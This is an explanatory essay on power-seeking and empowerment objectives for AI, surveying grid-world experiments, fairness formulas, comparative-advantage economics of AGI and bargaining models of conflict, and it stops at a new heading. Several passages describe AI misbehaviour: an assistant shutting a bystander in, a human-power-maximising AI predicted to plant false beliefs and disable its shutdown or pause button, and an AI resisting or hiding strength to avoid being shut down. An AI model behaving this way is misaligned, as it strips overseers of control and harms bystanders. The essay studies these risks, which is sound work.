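The results also depend on how the AI behaves while the human is learning. In the published experiments, the AI always moves at random during this phase. In early tests where it followed a fixed pattern instead, the human was usually easier to exploit later.

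The grids are tiny, and Harris and simonsdsuo said their conclusions rested on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments but could report only a few. They also noted that real rewards are often sparser than theirs, with a few outcomes mattering far more than the rest. They expected misalignment by default to be fairly robust, but wrote that it would be good news if they were wrong.

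### Later experiments

Harris's team released their software, POWERplay, so that others could repeat the experiments. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, cites it as having made the incentive to seek power measurable, but no one seems to have independently replicated the correlations.

The closest later test uses empowerment instead of POWER. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum, and its empowerment measures control over its own angle, so neither agent's objective includes the other's position. Each agent accounts for the other's actions by treating them as noise, and a calculation finds a Nash equilibrium between the two agents.

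When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung its pendulum upright and held it there, and the tendon kept the weaker agent from doing the same. When the two were similarly strong, both could hold their pendulums upright together, but each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a weak partner. So agents that care only about their own situations can still come into conflict if a physical connection lets one restrict the other.

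The researchers then gave one agent the aim of raising its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner could now get upright in many cases where it had been too weak before, and it needed less strength when the helper was stronger.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents had no other aim, they all ended up heading the same way, and each gradually lost control over its own direction. When each agent tried to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the agents' average empowerment, or power-to, stayed much higher than when none of them sought it.

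Yang and colleagues again use small grids, this time with an AI assistant, its user and a bystander. Both people again follow fixed policies. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts, depending on what it could do and how it tried to help its user. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot trained only to increase a human's power learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and then get out of the human's way.

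## Machines built to widen people's options

The robot that fetched the key and unlocked the door didn't know where the person wanted to go. Its only aim was to increase her power. Several research groups have proposed this aim for AI assistants, because someone who can reach more futures is more likely to be able to reach the one she wants.

An assistant that widens a person's options doesn't have to guess her goal. The usual approach is to infer the goal from her behaviour and then help her achieve it, but the assistant may help with the wrong goal because people change their minds, make mistakes and want things it never considered. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) connects widening people's options to the argument that AI systems will seek power. If more options help with almost any goal, an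 AI can help people whose goals it doesn't know by giving them options.

### From opening doors to writing code

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot mistakenly infers that she wants door B and opens only B. A robot that instead maximises her empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two would not add to her options, because door A is too small for her and door D leads to the same place as C.

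They compared the two approaches on a small grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal.

| How the assistant helped | Person reached the goal | Average steps, if successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
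| Inferred the goal, with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so they stayed stuck. Maximising empowerment always worked but took longer, so it is the better method only when the assistant has a poor idea of what the person might want.

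Du and her co-authors also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. With an ordinary copilot, players landed successfully 17 percent of the time. When the copilot also got a small reward for keeping a variety of future positions within reach, they succeeded 33 percent of the time, mainly because it kept the craft steady. But when this reward was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

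Hovering keeps more options open than landing does, but the player wants to land. Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar problem with a helper that maximised the number of squares another agent could reach. The helper learned to hold down a switch that kept a door open for the other agent. But when the other agent's goal was in a dead end, a helper that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because few squares can be reached from a dead end. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

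*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more serious example. A couple who have a child can no longer take many of the holidays they once could, but we don't want AI assistants to discourage people from having children.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, empowering someone helps her get what she wants. If her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, she can eventually reach any state, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then her average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the square root of her effective empowerment. This is an average over goals, so a person with a particular goal could still do badly.

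In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a coding assistant. Much of a program is predictable, so typing those parts involves few real choices. They trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. They located that point by using a language model to estimate the probability of each continuation and choosing the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 0.73 and all four have 0.22. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant would write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

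In a test, 18 people preferred this assistant to a more talkative one 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, but they accepted them 31 percent more often. The study was small, but it shows that the idea can work outside games.

### Adding a bystander

Each of these assistants was built to help one person or agent. In one of Franzmeyer's experiments, a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect a player by blocking its chasers. The researchers counted how often the chasers caught the player, so the result did not account for the options the chasers lost.

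*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second person to the grid. The assistant serves the *user* but not the *bystander*. Each person gets a reward for reaching a goal, and neither reward depends on the other's. They can stand on the same goal square at the same time, so they have no reason to compete for it.

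An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment doesn't know the user's goal or the bystander's. It simulates each of the user's possible first moves many times, with everyone moving at random afterwards, and estimates how much knowing the first move helps predict where the user ends up. It then learns to bring about states where this estimate is high. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if she has less empowerment than she would with an assistant that acted at random.

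In one layout, the user starts in a corner behind some blocks, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes a block into the hallway, which frees the user and shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, or it could have pulled the block back afterwards, but its objective didn't include the bystander's options.

Yang and colleagues then generated 400 layouts and varied the assistant's abilities and method of helping. Some assistants moved around the grid and pushed or pulled the blocks next to them. Others had no body and could move any block, and some of these could also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

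Assistants that could freeze the bystander produced both the highest and the lowest rates of harm to her. One that tried to get the user to an inferred goal reduced her empowerment in 96 percent of layouts, while one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27 percent. A likely reason is that an assistant pursuing a particular destination benefits from freezing anyone who might get in the way, and loses nothing by freezing her at other times. For an assistant that maximises empowerment, freezing the bystander helps only if she would otherwise limit the user's next few moves. It can also reduce the user's empowerment, because people can't walk through each other, and a bystander frozen in a narrow passage blocks the user from reaching everything behind her.

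Giving an assistant more abilities didn't always make it more harmful. An assistant without a body can't block anyone by standing in a hallway, and one that can pull blocks as well as push them can undo its mistakes. In the hand-designed layouts, an assistant that could only push blocks helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do may therefore make it less useful without making it safer for other people.

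### When the bystander must lose

Yang and her co-authors also prove a condition under which the bystander is certain to lose. Call an action a *trade-off* if it gives the user more empowerment, and the bystander less, than some other action the assistant could have taken. If an assistant takes such actions more often than a random assistant would, the bystander loses at least

(number of extra trade-offs) × (smallest loss from each) − (the most she could gain from everything else the assistant does differently)

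Suppose an assistant closes passages on the bystander ten more times than a random assistant would, and she loses at least 0.2 bits each time. If she gains at most 0.5 bits from the rest of its behaviour, her net loss is at least 10 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits.

The proof is mostly routine, and it doesn't show how often trade-offs will come up, which depends on the surroundings. In these grids, the harm came mainly from bottlenecks, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time. An assistant on an open field would have little opportunity to trap anyone.

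Such harm would probably be less common elsewhere than in the 400 layouts. The program that generates the layouts boxes the user in and gives the bystander a clear path to her goal, so the user has a lot to gain and the bystander a lot to lose. On the other hand, a trained assistant counts as harmless if it does only as much damage as a random one, which may push a block into the bystander's path by accident.

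There is little evidence yet from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses a large number of conversations with AI assistants and finds that the assistants have the potential to disempower their users. It leaves to future work how users may disempower one another through AI.

### Adding up two people's empowerment

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts, which differed only in the positions of the goals and the keys people had to collect first. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push a block there.

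The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 affected layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. Her reward also rose, but the user's fell significantly.

Whether this trade-off is a good one depends on what the assistant owes to each person. Yang and her co-authors suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower reward for its user may better fit the values of society as a whole. Users may also want such an assistant for their own reasons. Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who tests assistive robots, has said that a patient won't use a device regularly unless it makes the caregiver's life a lot easier.

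The method may be hard to use among many people, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do. A plain sum also allows an assistant to take everything from one person if another gains slightly more. If a bystander loses her only 2 bits and the user gains 2.1, the sum goes up.

### An objective for everyone

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to avoid this problem in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They start by estimating how many goals each person can effectively attain, adding up the squares of her chances of attaining each one. Someone who can choose freely among eight goals scores 8, or 3 bits, which equals her empowerment.

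Unlike empowerment, this measure takes human error into account. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but most people choose badly from a very long menu. Heitzig and Potham use β for how reliably a person picks the option she wants, and calculate that the best menu has about *e*^β − 1 options. That is about six options if β is 2, and 19 if β is 3.

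To combine people, the AI divides 1 by each person's number of attainable goals, adds up the results, and tries to make the total as *small* as possible. The table compares this with a plain sum of bits:

| Ann's goals | Ben's goals | Sum of bits (higher is better) | Heitzig and Potham's total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1.000001 |

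The sum of bits is the same whether Ann and Ben have four goals each or Ann has two and Ben has eight, but Heitzig and Potham's total is better when they have four each. In the last row, Ann has lost her last real choice and Ben has gained almost a million options. This is a huge improvement on the first row by the sum of bits, but a loss by Heitzig and Potham's total. No gain for Ben could make up for Ann's loss, because she alone contributes 1 to that total.

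The AI is also designed to avoid large swings in power over time, so it applies an exponent slightly above 1 to each period's total, which gives extra weight to bad periods. It then adds up the results, discounting later periods. It chooses better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one, in case the formula leaves out something important about power.

Heitzig and Potham's experiment with the key and the door involved only one person, so it tested whether a robot can learn to help someone but not how it would treat people whose interests conflict. Their other predictions come from analysing simple cases, and some are worrying. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would then permanently lose its help. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might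 also disable a button that only paused it. So an AI that aims only to increase people's power could still take away their control over the AI.

### Whose options count

A formula that adds up power has to settle how much one person's loss matters compared with other people's gains. In their 2026 follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham derive their answer from a list of conditions, including these:

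- Power counts equally, whoever has it.
- Moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, provided she doesn't overtake him.
- Some losses are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.
- Adding a person with unlimited power makes no difference.

Together with some more technical conditions, these determine everything in the formula except a number ξ (xi), which sets how strongly the formula protects people with few options. The AI raises each person's number of attainable goals to the power ξ before dividing, so the table above uses ξ = 1.

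That setting protects Ann against gains to Ben, but not against gains to Ben and Cat together. If all three have two goals each, the total is 1.5. If Ann drops to one goal while Ben and Cat rise to ten each, the total falls to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, which counts as an improvement. In general, Ann's last choice is safe from gains to *k* other people who each start with two goals if

*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

ξ would have to be about 33 to keep gains to eight billion people from outweighing one person's loss. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options. Heitzig and Potham concede that their conditions may seem extreme, but defend them with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

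The formula also needs a list of the people it covers. Every person on the list makes the total worse, so each birth does too, even if the child will have thousands of options and nobody else loses any. Deaths would improve the total if the AI removed dead people from the list. To prevent this, the AI would have to keep them on the list as people with no choices left.

A plain sum of bits has the opposite problem. Ten people with two options each have a total of 10 bits, while two people with 16 options each have 8, so the AI would favour a large population with few options each. An average avoids both results, but it rises when people with few options are no longer counted. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population size, and about who counts as human, are likely to arise when an AI affects very large numbers of people.

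Designers can also leave people out deliberately. Myers and colleagues warn that historical inequalities make choosing whom to empower sensitive. They add that reversing a single sign would make their assistant minimise someone's empowerment, which could be used against political opponents.

Another question is which goals to count. Heitzig and Potham leave people's power over one another to future research, but their formula already has implications for it. Suppose Ann and Ben can each go to any of four places, including home, so the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. An AI could give Ann a key that locks Ben in his house. She could then go to any of her four places and either lock him in or leave him free, which gives her eight attainable goals.

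The AI averages over all the goals Ann might have instead of predicting which she holds, and half of them now involve locking Ben in. He can still be sure of staying home, but he has only an even chance of reaching each of the other three places, so his score falls from 4 to 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75. The total rises from 0.5 to about 0.70, and the AI keeps the key. If its list of Ann's possible goals covered only her own whereabouts, the key would add nothing to her score and, by the AI's calculation, take nothing from Ben's.

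## How trade can widen both parties' options

An agent can widen other people's options without aiming to. Trade can give both parties more options when each cares only about itself, even if one is better at everything. Economists explain this with *comparative advantage*, an idea they trace to David Ricardo.

Suppose Ann and Max each work a ten-hour day and use both food and tools. Max, who could be a person, a company or an AI, is far more productive than Ann.

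| | Food per hour | Tools per hour | What one unit of food costs to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Max** | 50 | 100 | 2 tools |
| **Ann** | 2 | 1 | Half a tool |

The last column shows the *opportunity cost* of food, which is how many tools each of them gives up to grow one unit. Max grows food 25 times as fast as Ann, but he gives up four times as many tools for each unit. Ann therefore has a comparative advantage in food, and Max has one in tools.

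Suppose they trade one tool for one unit of food. Ann spends the day growing 20 units of food and trades them for 20 tools, when she could have made only 10 tools herself. Max gives 20 tools for food that would have taken him 24 minutes to grow, enough time for him to make 40 tools. Both gain, though Max gains only 20 tools, or 2 percent of the 1,000 he could make in a day.

Any price between half a tool and two tools per unit of food would leave both better off. If Max is the only buyer and won't negotiate, he can offer slightly more than half a tool, and Ann gains almost nothing. If many buyers like Max compete for her food, they bid the price up towards two tools, and Ann gets nearly all the gain.

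### When an offer can only add options

On her own, Ann can have 20 food, 10 tools, or any mixture that takes ten hours to produce. Max's offer lets her have more tools with any amount of food below 20:

| Food Ann keeps | Tools if she works alone | Tools if she trades |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ann can ignore the offer, so it seems that it can only help her. This is true provided that her *outside option*, which is what she gets if she refuses to deal with Max, stays as it was. More exactly, the condition is that

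every future Ann could reach before the offer, she can still reach by refusing it

After the offer, her option set includes everything she can reach by refusing or accepting. If she can still reach everything she could before by refusing, the offer can't shrink that set. Her POWER can't fall either, because her best option after the offer is at least as good as her best option before it, whatever her goal is.

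A robber's demand fails the condition, since a victim who refuses is worse off than if the robber had never come. But even if Max's offer meets the condition, Ann can still end up with fewer options, because the condition doesn't cover the other things Max does. He might make her a fair offer and then buy the field she rents. To judge whether his arrival has widened her options overall, we have to compare what she can reach now with what she could have reached if he had never come.

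### Losing options without any force

Suppose Ann grows 20 food a day on a rented field and pays 5 in rent, which leaves her with 15. Max can produce much more on the field than she can, so he offers the landlord the equivalent of 30 food a day. Ann can't match that, because it is more than her whole crop. Max is still willing to buy her food at the old price, but she has nowhere to grow it. If she had owned the field, the same offer would have made her richer, because she could have rented it to Max for 30 food a day and stopped working.

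Something like this happened to horses when motor vehicles appeared. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith points out that horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things and that their feed had become cheaper. But stables took up urban land and horses took up their owners' time, and people had found better uses for both. In his human example, agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves households in the area short.

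Trade can also take customers from someone else. Suppose Ben can grow one unit of food or make one tool an hour. Before Max came, Ben gave Ann 8 tools a day for 10 units of food, which saved him two hours compared with growing it himself. Now Max gives her 10 tools for the same food. Matching that would take Ben ten hours, as long as growing the food himself, so he would gain nothing. Nor would he gain by trading with Max at that price. He can still do everything he could do alone, but he has lost an option that depended on Ann's choosing to trade with him.

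### Taking things that nobody owns

An agent can also reduce other people's options by taking something nobody owned. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought people could make unowned things their own by working on them, provided they left "enough and as good" for others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick adopted a weaker version of this condition, which he called the Lockean proviso.

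In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) explains why Locke's version may be too strict. Once people have claimed all the land, the next person can't claim any. If that counts as harming her, the person who took the last plot was wrong to take it. But then the person who took the second-to-last plot left no plot that anyone else could rightly take, so he was wrong to take his too. The same argument applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

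Nozick separates losing the chance to *own* something from losing the freedom to *use* it, and his proviso counts only the second kind of loss. Someone can't gain permanent ownership of an unowned thing if this worsens the position of people who are no longer free to use it, unless he compensates them.

Taking a grain of sand from Coney Island easily passes this test, but taking the only water hole in a desert and charging whatever you like for the water fails it. Nozick would also restrict what an owner can charge if every other water hole later dries up, even if the owner did nothing to cause it. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, because he hasn't deprived anyone of anything they could have used. The proviso also doesn't count harm from competition, so Ben couldn't use it to complain about Max.

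Nozick's test can therefore miss a large loss of options. For example, if an AI claimed distant galaxies that nobody was using yet, people would lose the option of using them in the future.

The test is also easy to pass because it is based on people's overall welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, someone who loses the use of some land has no complaint if other effects of private property make up for the loss. The baseline is also low. Nozick never specifies it fully, but it is something like how well off that person would have been if all natural resources had stayed unowned.

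Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, objects to this baseline. In his example, two people live off land that neither owns, until one of them takes it all and hires the other to work on it. Here is his example with Max and Ann in those roles and with invented numbers for their bushels of wheat:

| | Max gets | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the land | 100 | 100 |
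| Max takes it and hires Ann | 150 | 110 |
| Ann takes it and is as good an organiser as Max | 110 | 150 |
| Ann takes it and is a better organiser than Max | 160 | 180 |

Nozick compares only the first two rows and concludes that Max may keep the land, because Ann gets 10 bushels more than before. Cohen asks why she should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served", especially if she held back only out of consideration for Max. Both of them do better in the last row than with Max in charge, yet under Nozick's test Max could still keep the land. His claim would be just as good if Ann had thought of the more productive way of working and he had merely paid her to carry it out.

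Cohen also notes that Ann must now work under Max's orders, although he leaves this out of his calculations. This is the most important change to her option set. She could previously grow 100 bushels in her own way, but now she must work for Max or go hungry. Her income has risen, but her outside option has almost disappeared. Max can therefore satisfy Nozick's proviso and still leave Ann with far fewer options.

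A stricter test would compare Max's ownership with other ways of dividing the land. *Initial Acquisition* (2005) quotes the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who finds it odd to say that a property system hasn't harmed someone who starves under it but would have survived under another. But the essay also points out that every way of dividing resources is worse for somebody than some alternative, so a test that compared each division with all the alternatives would forbid every one of them.

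*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses a different baseline, the closest possible world in which the person taking the resource never existed. This seems a good way to judge the effect of a powerful newcomer, because it shows what everyone else could have reached without the newcomer. By this baseline, Max has still raised Ann's income, because she would have grown only 100 bushels alone. But he has narrowed her options, because alone she could also have decided how to grow them.

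### Human work beside capable AI

Comparative advantage is also central to the debate about what people could earn alongside *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), used here to mean AI that can do every kind of paid work. Just as Ann can gain by trading with Max even though he is better at everything, people might gain by trading with AGI. But that gain is relative to what they would have without trading. If that isn't enough to live on, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that what they earn by trading will be.

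*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job, given enough computing power, or *compute*. The amount of compute keeps growing but is always finite, so using it for one job means not using it for another. In the long run, people doing work that AI also does earn the value of the compute it would take to replace them. People whose work isn't worth automating earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

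The same is true of Ann if several buyers like Max compete for her food. A day of her work saves a buyer 24 minutes, so she earns the 40 tools he can make in that time. Now suppose every buyer becomes twice as fast at everything, so Max can make 2,000 tools a day instead of 1,000. A buyer can then do Ann's day of work in 12 minutes, but he can also make 40 tools in that time, so she still earns 40.

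In Restrepo's model, too, wages level off while the economy grows along with its compute. Labour's share of total income is at most

(human work) / (human work + compute)

where human work is measured by the compute that would replace it. If the economy has as much compute as human work, labour's share is at most 50 percent. If it has 99 times as much, the share is at most 1 percent, although wages may be no lower. Restrepo cites other researchers' estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that total compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, labour's share would become practically zero.

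He also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way. This is the argument about Ann's offer applied to a whole society, and it depends on the same condition. People in the zone would need land and energy, and if these are scarce, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

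Restrepo accepts that his argument fails in that case, but he expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because total income from wages and resources such as land would still rise. This is more reassuring for people who own land than for those who rent it. Even if total wages hold up, an individual worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns to do the last task that only people with her skills could do.

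In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into tasks of varying complexity, with AI taking over harder and harder ones. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, but they collapse if AI reaches a limit on the complexity of what people can do. Scarce resources that nobody can produce more of could make the fall worse, while automating research could raise the income of both workers and owners.

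Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, concentrates on scarce resources. Barnett starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land. With invented exponents, it might be

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. AGI can do the same work as people, so adding AGIs has the same effect on wages as adding workers:

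| What changes | Wages, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour grows 10 times | 40% |
| Labour and capital both grow 10 times | 79% |
| Labour and capital both grow 1,000 times | 50% |
| Labour and capital both grow 1,000 times, and technology doubles | 100% |

In the first row, wages fall because there aren't enough factories, roads and machines for all the new workers. More capital helps, but the fixed supply of land still pulls wages down. Better technology can make up for this, and Barnett thinks it might for many years. But he doubts technology can improve forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

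In the past, wages couldn't stay below the level people need to survive, because workers would die and the survivors' labour would become more valuable. AGI could remove this limit if it needs less energy than a person does to do the same work. Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 20-year estimate is especially uncertain because it depends on whether AI grows faster than the infrastructure it needs. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity.

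Noah Smith argues that it can make sense to employ a human even for a job that an AI does better. In his example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. Using the compute as a doctor would give up the extra $1,000 it could produce as an engineer, so it makes sense to employ the human doctor. Smith argues that cheaper compute doesn't change this, because a richer society will keep finding valuable uses for compute.

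Trade protects people only if the supply of AI is limited by something people don't need, such as compute. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. If anyone could turn energy into more AI without limit, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks the rising cost of chip factories may prevent this, and he also favours legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

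Smith and Barnett therefore agree on most of the economics. Both accept that comparative advantage lets people keep earning something, and that scarce land and energy could make those earnings too low to live on. They disagree mainly about what will limit the growth of AI. People's outside option is fairly safe if the limit is the supply of chips, but not if chips become plentiful and the limit is land or energy.

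Other economics papers give different reasons why people might keep their jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work could remain human for a long time if automating it takes a great deal of compute. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check what AI produces and take responsibility for it. Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit and that AI can eventually do every task, so neither barrier is permanent in his model.

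### Evidence from 2026

AI doesn't yet do every kind of paid work, so data from 2026 can't settle what would happen if it did. So far, the effects on employment seem small. In June, *AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report* (Mallett, 2026) described research that found no noticeable effect on jobs or wages since 2019. In October, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). By November, *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that AI had begun to affect the labour market, though less than one might expect.

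Wages may be changing before employment does. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used records of how people use the AI assistant Claude to identify the occupations most exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in those occupations declined by 6.7 percent relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment.

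The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. In the example, Max would still buy Ann's food, but at a price that leaves him more of the gain.

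The study assumes that, without AI, pay in the two groups of occupations would have followed the same path. This is a strong assumption for a period that included a pandemic and high inflation, which affected low-paid workers differently from others. The study is early evidence that AI can lower some people's wages without taking their jobs, but other changes in the labour market could explain part of the result.

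## When a stronger agent gains more by taking than by trading

So far Max has got what he wanted from Ann by making offers. If he is much stronger than she is, he can also take her land by force. Taking pays him more than trading when

*V* − *C* > *G*

where *V* is what he could do with her resources, *C* is the cost of taking and holding them, and *G* is what he gains by trading with her.

In the example of food and tools, trade is worth 20 tools a day to Max. Suppose a workshop on Ann's land would let him make 30 more tools a day, but he would lose 5 a day by seizing and guarding the land. Taking it is then worth 30 − 5 = 25 tools a day, which is more than trade, so he takes it. If Ann built fences that raised his loss to 12, taking the land would be worth only 18 and he would go on trading.

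Ann could also give Max some of her tools to stay away. She normally ends a day of trading with 20. If she gives him 6, she keeps 14 and he has 26, one more than he would get by taking. But if the land were worth 50 to him, taking it would bring him 45, while all 20 of her tools would bring him only to 40. She could then avoid a fight only by giving up the land in return for at most 5 tools a day, the amount he would lose by seizing it, so she can lose nearly everything without any violence.

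### When the weaker side fights harder

The harder Ann resists, the less the stronger agent gains by taking, and she may resist harder than we would expect from her means. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have more reason to put their resources into fighting.

A simple model shows how this works. Max and Ann each divide their resources between producing and fighting. Whatever they produce goes into a common pot, and they split the pot according to how much each spends on fighting. If Max spends *x* and Ann spends *y*,

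Max's share = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of conflict. If Max spends twice as much as Ann, he gets twice her share when *m* is 1 and 16 times her share when *m* is 4. As Hirshleifer (1989) explains in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, such a share can also stand for the chance of winning the whole prize. These are the results when each side makes its best choice given the other's:

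| Max and Ann start with | Decisiveness | They spend on fighting | Left in the pot | They end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 25 and 25 |
| 90 and 10 | 1 | 21.6 and 10 | 68.4 | 46.8 and 21.6 |
| 90 and 10 | 4 | 19.2 and 10 | 70.8 | 66.0 and 4.8 |

In the first row, Max starts with 50% more than Ann, but they end up equal. Each unit either of them spends on fighting shrinks the pot by one unit, and the side with the smaller share bears less of that loss. In the second row, Ann spends everything she has on fighting and ends up with more than twice what she started with.

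The paradox fails in the third row, where the only change is that conflict is more decisive. Max starts with nine times as much as Ann and ends with nearly 14 times as much. Hirshleifer likewise finds that the richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. He uses the paradox to explain why politics often moves income from the rich to the poor.

An AI that could disable its opponents before they responded would make conflict very decisive. The model also counts a unit of Ann's effort as equal to a unit of Max's, which would be wrong if Max had much better weapons. The model therefore offers some reassurance about an AI that is merely rich, but very little about one that can win quickly.

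In all three rows, fighting uses up between 29 and 50 of the 100 units the two sides started with. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue that the real costs of conflict are considerably larger than economists' usual estimates of waste. The two sides could share what they would save by not fighting, so it is puzzling that they ever fight.

### Why a growing power can't make a believable promise

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that an explanation of war must show why states don't agree on a division that both sides would prefer to fighting. The lack of a world government to stop them from using force isn't enough to explain war. One reason they fail to agree is that each side knows its own strength best and gains by exaggerating it. Another is that a side whose strength is growing can't commit to keeping the agreement once it is stronger.

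Suppose Max has just arrived and is still weak. He and Ann share a valley that will yield 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the damage cuts the yield to 80. Ann has a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but only a 20 percent chance from next year on.

If Ann attacks now, she can expect 0.7 × 80 × 10 = 560. Max would gladly promise her 60 a year instead. She would then get 600 over the ten years and he would get 400, compared with the 240 he could expect from a war now.

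But from next year Max could expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year by fighting, so he would no longer accept 40, and Ann would get at most 36 a year. Even if he gave her the whole yield this year, she could expect no more than 100 + 9 × 36 = 424, so she attacks now. Even if Max is sincere, his promise fails because Ann can see that he will have a reason to break it.

Powell (2006) also finds this mechanism when a side would gain a lot by striking first in a surprise attack, and when the dispute is over something that affects future strength, as when the powers bargained over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. If Ann gives Max a field to keep the peace and the field makes him stronger, he can ask for another one next year.

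In these models the rising side wants peace, because its position will improve. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War and went to war anyway. So we can't assume that an AI would stay peaceful just because it was growing stronger.

People who expect an AI to become much harder to control also have a reason to shut it down while they can, which gives the AI a reason to resist or hide its strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to governments and concludes that there is a significant risk that one state will attack another to stop it from developing superhuman AI first.

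### Whether an AI would leave people's resources alone

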